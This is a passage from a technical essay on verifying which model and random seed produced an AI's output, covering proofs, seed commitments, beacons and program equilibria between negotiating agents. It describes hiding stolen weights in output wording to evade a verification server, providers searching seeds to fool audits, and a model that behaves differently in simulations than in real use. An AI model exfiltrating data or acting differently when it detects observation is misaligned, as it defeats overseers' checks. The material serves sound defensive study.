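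The verifier needs no seed to apply Token-DiFR at a temperature of 0. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked five public services running Llama 3.1 8B this way. Groq's answers were close to those of the uncompressed model, and SiliconFlow's resembled those of the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three services differed more, but two of them used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the gap. Such a spot check can find honest mistakes, but a dishonest provider could pass it by using the full model only for requests at a temperature of 0.

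Activation fingerprints compare the network's internal values instead of its tokens. One scheme, TOPLOC, records the 128 largest values from the last hidden layer. Activation-DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced alongside Token-DiFR, multiplies the full list of values by a random matrix that both parties share. This reduces thousands of numbers to a few while roughly preserving the distances between lists. Activation-DiFR needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights in Qwen3 30B. It also needed 25 to 75 per cent less data from the provider than TOPLOC to detect 8-bit stored results with the same accuracy.

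A provider could write any text, run it through the right model and get a perfect Activation-DiFR fingerprint. In the tests, Activation-DiFR could not reliably detect a wrong seed, and it would miss a bug like Anthropic's if the network's values were correct. Karvonen and colleagues therefore suggest combining it with Token-DiFR when the stakes are high.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A verifier needs the weights to use Token-DiFR or a fingerprint, so customers of a closed model cannot use either. They can, however, check a zero-knowledge proof without the weights. The provider publishes a commitment, a short value that binds the provider to those weights without revealing them, and attaches a proof to each answer. Anyone can then check that the committed model carried out the specified calculation.

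Generating a proof used to take prohibitively long. Karvonen and colleagues cite 2,646 seconds per token for one system on Llama 2 7B. For another, zkLLM, they cite 803 seconds per pass through Llama 2 13B and repeat an estimate of 18 days for 2,000 tokens, which assumes a separate proof for every token. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) divide the same 803 seconds by the 2,048 tokens in the pass and get 0.39 seconds per token. One proof can cover a whole text because all the tokens are already known, which is also why Token-DiFR needs only one pass.

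The computation needed for proofs has since fallen much further. Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype, in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100 for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. The table compares it with systems that Xia and colleagues list. The comparison is rough because the hardware and security levels differ.

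| System | Model | Seconds per token | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 13B | 0.39 | One A100 |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 0.34–0.47 | Server without a GPU |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | 0.30 | Server without a GPU |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 0.019 | One H100 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.009 | One H100 |

FlashProve still takes about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens, the longest FlashProve can handle, is almost 19 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

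For an agent that samples, FlashProve proves less than these figures suggest. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that it covers a version of the model with whole-number arithmetic and deterministic decoding, so a randomly sampled answer may differ from the one proved. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point serving matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. FlashProve also has a looser rule that permits other tokens, but a proof under that rule gives less assurance.

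Other provable versions of models also differ from the originals. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation and proves only a sample of a model's layers. On ordinary text, its provable version and the standard 32-bit version disagreed about the most likely next token roughly 15 per cent of the time. *Sable* (2026) presents a system that fixes every rounding step and takes 0.016 to 0.024 seconds per token for a model with 32 billion parameters, but does not yet hide the weights. A provider has to serve the provable version for its proofs to cover the answers customers receive. In principle, a proof could also include the sampler, since sampling with a known seed is arithmetic too.

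Methods with less overhead also appeared in 2026. With *TensorCommitments* (2026), the provider sends 880 bytes of cryptographic commitments and supporting data for an answer of 512 tokens, and the work of both parties adds about 1 per cent to the running time of Llama 2 13B. *EigenAI* relies on exact replay and does cover the random draw. The provider's receipt records the seed and the decoding settings, so customers can get varied answers by changing the seed and still have each one checked. The verifier needs the same type of chip as the provider, but gets a yes-or-no result for a single text instead of an average over thousands of tokens.

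### The verification server

Rinberg and colleagues use the same token scores to guard against an attacker who takes control of the server running a model and hides information, such as the model's weights, in the wording of the model's answers. In their design, a gateway logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server recomputes a random sample of the answers with a trusted copy of the model, and security staff investigate large discrepancies. If 1 per cent of messages are suspect, a random sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one suspect message.

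The seed limits how much anyone can hide. If *A*ₜ is the number of tokens that the verifier would accept at position *t*, then

hidden bits ≤ Σ log₂ *A*ₜ

A position can hide a bit only if more than one token is acceptable there, and two near-tied tokens allow one bit. Rinberg and colleagues suggest, as a rough summary of their experiments, that 2 per cent of positions have two acceptable tokens. At that rate, a 500-token answer could hide at most about 10 bits.

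They tested the design on four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. About 0.1 per cent of honest tokens from Qwen3 30B got the worst possible score, so they added a rule for tokens that fail the score test. If such a token is among the model's eight most likely, the verifier marks it as suspicious and assumes that it hides at most three bits. Otherwise, the verifier marks it as dangerous. With this rule, hidden information could take up less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic's capacity. They estimate that copying out a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

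That 200-fold slowdown is relative to someone who could send any token, or about 16 bits per token. In Karvonen and colleagues' data, ordinary text from Qwen3 30B had a cross-entropy of only 0.27, or about 0.39 bits per token, while the bound of 0.5 per cent allows about 0.08. If hidden messages already have to pass as normal output, the slowdown is closer to fivefold, though prompts that invite varied answers would change both numbers. The false-alarm rate is also unclear. The paper's abstract gives a rate below 10⁻², or 1 per cent of tokens, but its list of contributions gives 0.01 per cent. In 500-token answers, a rate of 1 per cent would produce about five false alarms per answer, while 0.01 per cent would produce about one in every twenty answers.

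The bound also depends on conditions that the token scores cannot confirm:

- The verification server runs its code correctly and does not leak the weights itself.
- The log contains every message that left the data centre, and nobody has altered it.
- Nobody can predict or influence which messages the server will check.
- Information cannot leave by another route, such as the timing of the answers.
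- Nobody can choose or bias the random numbers.

Rinberg and colleagues are inconsistent about the last condition. Their main threat model allows outside attackers to set the seed, but their appendix requires that no attacker can influence it. The stricter version is safer for an operator. Someone who could try many seeds and keep the most convenient result would score zero at every token, because the text does follow from the seed.

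Although the two papers share several authors, they also differ on whether users should be able to set the seed. Karvonen and colleagues want providers to let customers set it for each request so that they can check the answers, whereas Rinberg and colleagues advise against letting users set seeds at all.

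## Choosing who supplies the random numbers and when they are revealed

A provider that picks its own seed can run the purchasing agent with 100 different seeds, keep the answer it likes best and log only that answer's seed. A replay with the logged seed will still match every token, but it can't show how many other seeds the provider tried.

If an outcome has probability *p* and the provider tries *k* independent seeds, it finds the outcome at least once with probability

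1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If the provider tries 100 seeds, it has about a 63 per cent chance of finding one that produces an outcome with a 1 per cent probability. With 300 seeds, the chance is about 95 per cent. If the agent answers in one word, the search takes almost no compute, since the provider computes the logits once and repeats only the sampling step. If the agent reasons first, each seed takes a full run, which may still be worth the money on a large order. Doing this for every order would shift the agent's average behaviour, which a distribution test could detect, but doing it once would leave no visible trace in the average.

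A provider can still influence the output when someone else chooses the seed. Adding a space to the agent's hidden instructions changes the logits, which can change which token is sampled even with the same seed. The provider must fix everything it controls before it learns the random numbers. Rinberg and colleagues therefore want the random numbers tied to the request, the settings fixed for the session, and a limit on restarts that an auditor can check.

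### Commitments

A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The provider chooses a secret seed *s* and a long random number *r*, and publishes

*c* = H(*s*, *r*)

where H is a hash function. Later it opens the commitment by publishing *s* and *r*, and anyone can recompute *c*. The hash hides *s* until then, and the provider can't feasibly find a different pair that gives the same *c*. Without *r*, a supplier could hash all 4.3 billion possible 32-bit seeds and see which one matches.

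For the purchasing agent, the provider might publish the commitment *c* in the morning, use the seed *s* to answer an offer at noon, and open *c* in the evening. The provider can't have chosen the seed to suit the offer unless it knew the offer in advance. But if the supplier sends the same form every week, or is working with the provider, the provider can try different seeds before it publishes *c*.

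The provider must also say in advance which seed belongs to which request. If it publishes 1,000 commitments and later picks one for each request, it can try up to 1,000 seeds and use the one whose output it prefers. *Seal, Then Sample* measures a similar search in a system that checks a random sample of a model's calculation. When the sample depends only on what the provider has committed to, the provider can fabricate a step, see whether the sample would include it, and start again if so. With GPT-2, one attempt took 12.5 milliseconds, so 10,000 attempts would take about two minutes. The paper proposes that a separate service record exactly one commitment per request before anyone knows the random challenge that determines the sample.

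A second defence for audits is to make more checks. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system for proving that a commercial service ran the model it advertises. The system makes 105 random checks in each of three groups. A provider that cheats on half the work in one group passes with a probability of about 1 in 2¹⁰⁵, so even 2⁶⁴ attempts would almost certainly fail. This defence doesn't work for an agent's choices, because an outcome with a 1 per cent probability has to remain possible, and a provider with 100 tries will usually find it.

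### Flipping a coin with the counterpart

Manuel Blum's *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, from 1981, imagines a divorced couple in different cities who want to toss a coin for the car. Neither trusts the other to report the toss. Blum's solution relied on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, but a hash commitment does the same job. The company and its supplier could use it like this:

1. The supplier sends its offer.
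2. The provider publishes a commitment to a secret number *a* and to the agent's full context and settings.
3. The supplier replies with a random number *b*.
4. The provider runs the agent with the seed H(*a*, *b*) and sends the answer.
5. The provider opens *a* to the supplier, and both *a* and the context to an overseer.

The supplier picks *b* without knowing *a*, and the provider fixes *a* before it sees *b*. If either of them picks at random, neither controls the seed. This is a compromise between the positions of Karvonen and colleagues and those of Rinberg and colleagues on customer-set seeds, because the customer contributes to the seed without choosing it. It does not help if an attacker inside the server works with the customer, since together they know both numbers before they have to fix either.

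The weak point is step 4, where the provider learns the result first. If the provider wants to decline but the draw is "accept", it can report a fault and ask to restart. One restart raises the chance of declining from 30 to 51 per cent, and three raise it to 76 per cent.

In *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips When Half the Processors Are Faulty* (1986), Richard Cleve proved that no two-party protocol fully solves this problem if the honest party must still produce a result when the other quits. In a protocol with *r* rounds, one of the parties can always shift the odds by an amount at least proportional to 1/*r*. In 2009 Tal Moran, Moni Naor and Gil Segev found a protocol that achieves this rate, so extra rounds help, but slowly.

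A contract can deal with quitting more simply. Suppose declining is worth 500 dollars more to the company than accepting. After an "accept", a restart has a 30 per cent chance of producing "decline", so it is worth 150 dollars on average. A penalty above that amount makes restarting unprofitable. The contract could also require a restart to reuse the same *a* and *b*, or treat silence as acceptance. *Seal, Then Sample* likewise leaves refusals to the rules of the service, which can tie retries to the original request and record missed deadlines.

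### Verifiable random functions

Silvio Micali, Michael Rabin and Salil Vadhan introduced verifiable random functions in a 1999 paper of that name. The function's owner holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. For each input, the owner uses the secret key to compute a value and a proof that the value is correct. Anyone with the public key can check the proof, but without the secret key the value is indistinguishable from a random number until the owner reveals it. Each input has only one valid value, so the owner cannot pick among several. Many digital signature schemes lack this property because they allow several valid signatures on the same message.

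The company could publish its public key when it launches the purchasing agent. For each order, it would first commit to the context and settings. The supplier would then send a random number, and the company would apply the function to that number, the commitment and the order number to get the seed. After the agent answers, the company would send the supplier the seed and its proof. This would reveal the draw for that order without exposing the company's private key, so the draws for other orders would stay secret.

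*Verifiable Random Sampling* (2026) points out that this protection depends on the key staying secret and the key holder not colluding with whoever chooses the input. Even if the key holder is honest, someone else who can see the values first can try many inputs and submit the one with the best result. The paper's own scheme uses a quantum computer instead of a secret key. The hash of the latest blockchain block determines a set of random quantum circuits, and the computer's measurements supply the random numbers.

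### Public beacons

A randomness beacon publishes a new random number at regular intervals. The one run by NIST, the US standards institute, issues 512 random bits every minute. Its users have to trust that nobody at NIST sees or sets the bits early. The drand network, run by a group of organisations called the League of Entropy, has a faster service that publishes a new value every three seconds. Its members compute each value jointly, so nobody can predict or change it unless a set minimum number of members cooperate.

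*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes how auditors use beacons. In the method suggested by NIST's beacon project, an auditor first publishes a statement *S* and later combines it with a beacon value *R*:

seed = H(*S*, *R*)

Election auditors similarly fix the list of ballots before drawing a random sample from it. For the purchasing agent, *S* would be a commitment to the order number, the context and the settings. The company might publish *S* at 12:00:20 and name the beacon value due at 12:01. Once that value appears, everything that determines the seed is fixed, and everyone could see a second *S* for the same order. But if the company could choose any beacon value from the past day, NIST's service would give it 1,440 seeds to try.

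The beacon also makes the seed public before the agent acts. To keep the draw private, the company can commit to a secret number *a* and use H(*S*, *R*, *a*), but it can then again refuse to open its commitment if it dislikes the result.

The table compares the methods for one request. Anyone computing or checking the draw also needs the weights, the settings and the full context, so a supplier who doesn't know the agent's price limit can check the seed but not the answer.

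| Source of the seed | Who can compute the draw before the agent acts | Who can only check it afterwards | Who can still influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's choice, logged | Provider | Overseer | Provider, by trying seeds |
| Provider's commitment | Provider | Supplier and overseer, after the opening | Provider, if it can foresee the request |
| Customer's choice | Customer and provider | Overseer | Customer, by trying seeds |
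| Coin flip | Provider, once it has *b* | Supplier and overseer, after the opening | Provider, by quitting |
| Verifiable random function | Provider, once the input is complete | Supplier and overseer, after they get the proof | Provider, by withholding the result or colluding over the input |
| Beacon | Everyone, once *R* is public | Nobody | The beacon's operators |
| Beacon and committed secret | Provider, once *R* is public | Supplier and overseer, after the opening | Provider, by refusing to open |

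### Systems that control a model's random numbers

Some recent systems use these methods only to decide what to audit. In *VeriLLM* (2025), each computer in a network commits to its intermediate results, and a hash of all the commitments then selects the positions to check. If the computers can see one another's commitments as they arrive, the last one to commit can work out which positions would be checked for several versions of its results before it posts one. Three other systems control the random numbers that select the tokens.

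*EigenAI* puts the seed in the customer's signed request, so the model's operator can't choose it. If someone disputes an answer, a committee repeats the run and votes on whether the output matches. Users have to trust that honest members control at least two thirds of the money the committee stakes on its good behaviour. They also rely on secure hardware to run the right code and on a separate network to preserve the records.

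The customer can still submit the same case with several seeds and cite only the favourable answer. This matters for deciding insurance claims and prediction markets, one of the uses that *EigenAI* proposes, because the party that submits the request may profit from the ruling. If the weights are public, that party could search for a favourable seed in private on the right type of chip. For such cases, the rules could require the seed to come from a beacon value published after someone files the claim.

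Song's system computes the random numbers from a secret key, which the provider commits to when it publishes the model's identifier. The customer and the provider each add a fresh random number for every request. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that the tokens follow the sampling rule, without revealing the key or the weights. But the provider can try many values of its own number, and Song states that the system's guarantees don't cover this attack. The default settings also allow just under half of the tokens to violate the sampling rule, so in a 100-token answer the provider could replace the one token that states the agent's decision. The proof is designed to catch providers that save money by running a cheaper model, and it gives much weaker evidence about any particular draw.

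*Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (Wong, Ciampi and Sarkar, 2026) proposes a blockchain in which miners compete to add blocks by answering users' prompts instead of solving the usual hash puzzles. A verifiable random function turns a seed into the model's random numbers, and the miner publishes these numbers with their proofs. The seed for the first prompt depends on the previous block, the miner's list of transactions, the prompt and the miner's public key. For later prompts, it also depends on the previous encrypted answer.

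A miner can get another seed by changing its list of transactions, but each attempt takes a new run of the model, and the miner still has to win the block. Choosing a seed is easier for miners who lose the race, because they can submit finished answers separately for a smaller reward and may pick the seed for those answers. Other participants check the calculation but don't require the seed to be random. Wong and colleagues have tested the system only in simulations with GPT-2. For language models, the system adds a little noise to the numerical form of the prompt, so the odds of each output are not exactly those of the original model.

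### The choice that rounding leaves

A provider may be able to choose between answers even when nobody can influence the seed. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that a 500-token answer has about ten positions with two acceptable tokens. A provider that knows all the random numbers in advance could try both tokens at each position and produce up to 2¹⁰ (1,024) texts that a tolerant check would accept. Many of these texts would lead to the same decision, especially if they diverge late, but the provider could still find a rare one that leads to a different decision.

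Exact replay closes this gap because only one text passes. Song narrows it by requiring the program to compute the final logits in FP32 instead of BF16. Suppose a token has a probability of 1 per cent and belongs to a group of tokens with a total probability of 5 per cent. By Song's approximate bound, a provider could get that token past the check up to 2.7 per cent of the time with BF16 logits and up to 1.02 per cent with FP32.

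Rinberg and colleagues suggest another method, in which a trusted system keeps the key and releases the random numbers for each token only after the server has committed to the previous one. At a near-tie, the provider can't know what text would follow either option, although it can still estimate which one makes its preferred outcome more likely. The cryptography takes little compute compared with running the model, but the server has to contact the trusted system for every token.

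### Who gets the seed, and when

An overseer can hold the seed, or the key that generates it, so that the provider can't search for random numbers that give the output it wants. If the overseer also has the full context, it can run its own copy of the agent first. The overseer should commit to its seeds in advance, because otherwise it could choose ones that make the agent look safer or more dangerous than it is.

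If the provider reveals the seed after the event, the overseer can check whether a refusal was really drawn at the agreed odds. The supplier can run the same check if it has the weights and the context, or it can accept the overseer's word. Checking afterwards holds the provider to account, but it comes too late to help a supplier decide whether to reserve stock.

Giving the supplier the seed before the agent acts can help with that decision, but only if the supplier can replay the run accurately. In the earlier example, the supplier earns 2.6 on average by always reserving stock and would earn 5.6 if it knew every draw. The table shows what it would earn with the seed if the agent reasons for 100 tokens before deciding, again assuming that once the supplier's replay diverges, the decision it predicts is independent of the agent's actual decision.

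| Chance that the replay matches all 100 tokens | Chance of acceptance after a forecast of "decline" | Supplier's best response to that forecast | Average earnings with the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (same set-up as the provider) | 7% | Don't reserve | 5.2 |
| 13% (different number of chips) | 61% | Reserve anyway | 2.6 |

With the less accurate replay, the chance of acceptance never falls below the 56 per cent at which reserving breaks even. The supplier would therefore reserve stock whatever the forecast, and the seed would be worth nothing to it. The seed has value only if the replay matches the whole text more than about 21 per cent of the time. A proof that the seed came from a beacon or a verifiable random function can show that the draw was honest, but it doesn't make the replay more accurate.

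Disclosing the seed also gives the supplier the opportunity that the provider had at the start. Suppose the agent has a 1 per cent chance of accepting an offer at an inflated price. A supplier with the seed, the weights and the context can test 100 wordings of the offer on its own copy of the agent and send one that the copy accepts. If each wording leads to a different line of reasoning, so that the results are roughly independent, the supplier will find at least one such wording about 63 per cent of the time. The company should therefore disclose the seed only after the supplier has committed to the exact text of its offer. The supplier can still use the forecast to decide whether to reserve stock.

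Committing to the text doesn't remove the other disadvantages of a visible draw. A company may accept these for delivery decisions if it wants its supplier to plan ahead, but it should use a separate secret seed for choices such as which deliveries to inspect.

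## Letting interacting programs use the same random numbers

In the loan game and the other games that Kovařík and colleagues study, only one player can simulate the other. If the company and its supplier both use AI agents and show each other the agents' programs, each agent can run a copy of the other before it acts. Whether this leads to cooperation can depend on whether the two agents use the same random numbers.

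### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the text of the other programs and then outputs an action. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player can gain by submitting a different program.

Tennenholtz's main example is the prisoner's dilemma. *49* (Filan, 2026), a podcast interview with the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld, uses a version in which each player either gives the other 3 dollars (cooperates) or takes 1 dollar (defects).

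| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting always earns a player one dollar more than cooperating, so without programs both players defect and get $1. Tennenholtz's program compares the text of the two submitted programs, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets $3. A player who submits anything else against it gets at most $1, because it defects.

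The same method works in other games. Tennenholtz proves that programs can support any outcome that players can reach by choosing independently, as long as it gives every player at least its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the other players can hold it to. If one player submits a different program, the others hold it to that payoff. Game theorists call such results folk theorems.

If each program cooperates only when the other's code is identical to its own, an extra space in one is enough to make both defect. A more robust program could search for a proof that the other will cooperate, but Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that this may be impossible if the other program is a large neural network. A program can run a copy of the network without proving anything about it. But if both programs follow the rule "run the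 other and do what it does", the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on, so neither ever acts.

### A small chance of stopping

The program in Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) breaks the loop by cooperating outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the other program and copies the result.

Two such programs always cooperate, because the last copy in the chain cooperates outright, so every program above it cooperates too. Each run ends the chain with probability ε, so the average number of runs, counting the real one, is 1/ε. If ε is 0.05, the average is 20 runs, and the chain exceeds 100 runs 0.6 per cent of the time.

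To see when this cooperation is stable, suppose one player submits a program that defects with probability *d*. Oesterheld's program sees a defection and copies it with probability (1 − ε)*d*, so the defecting player earns on average

*d* + 3[1 − (1 − ε)*d*] = 3 − (2 − 3ε)*d*

A program therefore gains nothing by defecting as long as ε is at most 2/3. With an ε of 0.05, a program that always defects earns 1.15 instead of 3. The calculation holds only if the program behaves the same way in a simulation as in reality. If it could recognise simulations and cooperate only in them, it would earn 4 every time.

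Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. With his program, the earlier rounds take place only in simulation. Neither player needs to know the other's random numbers.

### A common stopping point for three programs

With three players, each program has two others to run. At an ε of 0.05, each run starts an average of 1.9 more, so new copies appear faster than old ones stop. Cooper and colleagues show that for any ε below one half, the probability that the programs finish is at most ε/(1 − ε), which is about 5 per cent here.

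A program could run just one randomly chosen opponent, which works in some games but not in the paper's first example. In that game, players 2 and 3 each either give 3 to each of the three players or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can do nothing, move 3 from player 2 to player 3, or move 3 from player 3 to player 2. If players 2 and 3 both give and player 1 does nothing, everyone gets 6.

If player 2 takes instead, it gains 5. Player 3 can punish it by taking too, which makes player 2 lose 3, and player 1 can move another 3 away from player 2. Player 2 loses more than it gains only if both punish it. But player 1 has to know who started. If it runs only player 2's program and sees it take, it can't tell whether player 2 started or is punishing player 3.

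Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program choose the random numbers that its simulated copies receive. The program reads a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and the first one below ε marks the end. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04. The program then works in four steps:

1. It runs all three programs on the list from 0.04 onwards. They see a number below 0.1 and act at once, which gives round 1.
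2. It runs them on the list from 0.81 onwards. They work out round 1 for themselves and respond to it, which gives round 2.
3. It runs them on the list from 0.35 onwards, which gives round 3.
4. It responds to all three rounds with its real action.

Every copy stops at the same number, so the simulations can't multiply forever. Together they amount to a repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε, in which only the last round is real. A copy that receives the list from 0.81 onwards can't determine whether other numbers came before 0.81, and so can't determine whether it is in a simulation.

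The program should store its results because the same simulations recur. With an ε of 0.1, there are nine simulated rounds on average. For three players, nine rounds take 27 different simulations, but a program that stored nothing would run 262,143 simulations.

Player 1 can now see who took first. In this game each program can even use its own private list, as long as it gives that list to all the copies it runs. Each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action, so whether the two punishments happen together doesn't change the average payoffs. If player 2 always takes, it gains 5 each time, and it loses 6 with probability 1 − ε, the chance that the others have an earlier round to look at. Taking therefore brings no net gain on average if ε is at most 1/6.

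### Three pirates

Private lists fail when the punishers have to act together. In the paper's counterexample, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces, and each can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer:

- If all cooperate, each gets 10.
- A pirate who defects gets 14, and those who don't defect get nothing. If all three defect, the third pirate also gets nothing.
- If only one pirate hires a lawyer, it protects nobody, and it costs that pirate 1 when the others cooperate.
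- If two or more hire lawyers, every pirate gets 9, even one who defects.

Suppose each program uses a private list of random numbers, and the first pirate submits a program that defects for three quarters of all possible lists and cooperates for the rest. The program bases this decision on the number just after the stopping point, which is the same in every round of a simulation. Each of the other two pirates therefore sees either constant defection or none. Each sees defection with probability at most three quarters, independently of the other.

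Both hire a lawyer in at most 9/16 of games, and the first pirate then gets 9. In the remaining 7/16, it gets 14 with probability 3/4 and 10 otherwise, which averages 13. Its overall average is 10.75, so it gains by deviating. If the others punish by defecting instead, it still averages about 10.66.

With a shared list, both of the other pirates simulate exactly the same rounds, so they hire lawyers together. A pirate who always defects gets 14 if there are no earlier rounds and 9 otherwise:

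14ε + 9(1 − ε) = 9 + 5ε

This is no more than 10 if ε is at most 1/5. Cooper and colleagues show that no other deviation is beneficial for these values of ε either.

They also prove that, without shared randomness, no program that learns about the others only by running them can secure full cooperation among the pirates. In effect, such a program runs at a random depth of simulation and can see only what the others do at lower depths. The first pirate could defect from the greatest depth it reaches at least three quarters of the time onward. To make this unprofitable, the second pirate must be at least one level deeper three quarters of the time. But the second pirate could defect from that level on, so the first would have to be one level deeper still three quarters of the time, which contradicts the choice of its greatest depth.

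Tennenholtz's programs, which compare texts, can make the pirates cooperate without random numbers. Simulating programs that share random numbers can also make them cooperate, and their texts don't have to match character for character. More generally, Cooper and colleagues prove that with a shared list and a small enough ε, simulating programs can support every feasible outcome that gives each player strictly more than its minimax payoff.

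This includes outcomes that one player would rather avoid. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld says he has mixed feelings about folk theorems for this reason. For example, they allow an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60 per cent of the time. With the payoffs above, the first gets 1.8 and the second 3.4. Each does better than the 1 it would get from mutual defection, so neither gains by breaking the arrangement.

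### Two players

A shared list can help in other two-player games, though cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't require one. In another of the paper's examples, player 1 can keep 3 dollars or send them to player 2, who receives double and either keeps all 6 or returns 4. Suppose player 1 sends the money unless its simulations show player 2 keeping everything, and player 2's program keeps everything for a quarter of all lists. With separate lists and an ε of 0.1, player 2 averages about 2.3 dollars, more than the 2 it would get by always returning 4. With a shared list, player 1 usually detects that player 2 will keep everything in just those games where it would, so player 2 averages only 1.65 dollars.

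Player 1 can also protect itself without a shared list if player 2 submits a program that returns the money and simulates nobody. Player 1 then runs that program twice with independent random numbers and sends the money only if both runs return it.

### Aumann's correlated equilibrium

Game theorists used common random signals long before program games. In 1974 Robert Aumann introduced the correlated equilibrium, in which a device draws a combination of actions at random and privately shows each player only the action recommended to that player. The players know the probability of each combination. They are in equilibrium if each does best by following its recommendation when the others follow theirs.

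Suppose two negotiating agents can each be flexible or firm. If both are flexible, each gets 6. If only one is firm, it gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both are firm, they reach no deal and each gets 0. In the mixed equilibrium, each is flexible two thirds of the time and averages 4.67.

A device can do better by choosing with equal odds whether to advise both agents to be flexible, only the first to be firm, or only the second to be firm. An agent told to be firm knows that the other will be flexible, so it gets 7 by obeying and 6 otherwise. An agent told to be flexible knows that the other is equally likely to be flexible or firm, so it averages 4 by obeying and 3.5 by being firm. Both therefore follow the advice, and each averages 5.

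Aumann's device can't get the players 6 each, because an agent that knows the other will be flexible prefers to be firm. Similarly, no signal can make cooperation an equilibrium in the one-off prisoner's dilemma. Programs that simulate each other can support 6 each, because an agent that is firm in a simulated round faces a firm opponent later. Cooper and colleagues' shared list can coordinate the players' choices, as Aumann's device does, but it also ensures that every program responds to the same simulated past.

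A shared list of random numbers also allows outcomes that independent choices can't produce, such as two agents taking turns being firm. Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't cover these outcomes. In *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Fortnow (2008) credits Kalai and colleagues with a folk theorem for correlated play in a more general model of commitments.

### What two deployed models would need

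Cooper and colleagues suggest that the programs could be prompts that language models carry out. Two deployed models could rely on the result for shared randomness only if several conditions held.

| Condition | Does the theory assume it? |
|---|---|
| Each side can run the other's complete program | Yes |
| Both programs receive the same random sequence | Yes |
| A copy given the same inputs does exactly what the original would do | Yes |
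| Neither program acts on private random numbers | No, but it assumes that a simulation shows whether a program has read any |

The two companies could get a shared sequence from a public beacon if they fix their programs before the beacon publishes its value. Cooper and colleagues suggest putting a random seed in each program and combining the seeds bit by bit, so that 1011 and 0110 give 1101. As in the coin flip between the company and its supplier, each side must fix its seed before it sees the other's.

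The companies also have to use the same ε and the same public source. If their values of ε differ, the programs still finish, but they no longer play the same repeated game. If their sources differ, the programs are again using separate lists of random numbers.

Hardware noise makes faithful replay harder. Suppose ε is 0.1 and a model punishes its partner after any simulated defection. If one in 100 of a cooperative partner's simulated actions is wrongly a defection, the model will punish that partner in about 8 per cent of games. A more forgiving policy would reduce these mistakes but make real defection more attractive. The error rate may be much lower than the rate at which texts diverge, because a divergence matters only if it changes the action.

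In the theory, each program has private random numbers as well as the shared ones. If a simulated program reads its private numbers, the program simulating it receives a special symbol instead of an action and can punish it for that. Without this symbol, the first pirate could use private numbers to decide when to defect, and the others would again be unable to respond together. Rounding differences on a server would not produce the symbol, because the program never reads them as random numbers.

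The rule against private numbers also conflicts with the advice to keep a separate secret seed for choices such as which deliveries to inspect. Oesterheld suggests in the interview that programs could tolerate private randomness where it does little harm. His example is choosing a password, because only the threat of punishment would protect a password chosen with the shared numbers.

A supplier also can't run the complete program without the purchasing agent's other private inputs, such as its price limit. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends Oesterheld's approach to players with private information by letting their programs commit to disclosing it under certain conditions. It also uses a shared random device to make the simulations of several players stop at the same depth. But its programs have direct access to one another's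 action probabilities, whereas those of Cooper and colleagues get only sampled actions.

Deployed models may also be able to distinguish a simulation from a real negotiation. In the theory they can't, because a copy receives the same kind of input as the original, but a language model's context may include the time, tool results or messages that a simulation fails to reproduce. A model that detected the difference could cooperate in every simulated round and defect in the real one, and a shared random sequence would not prevent this.
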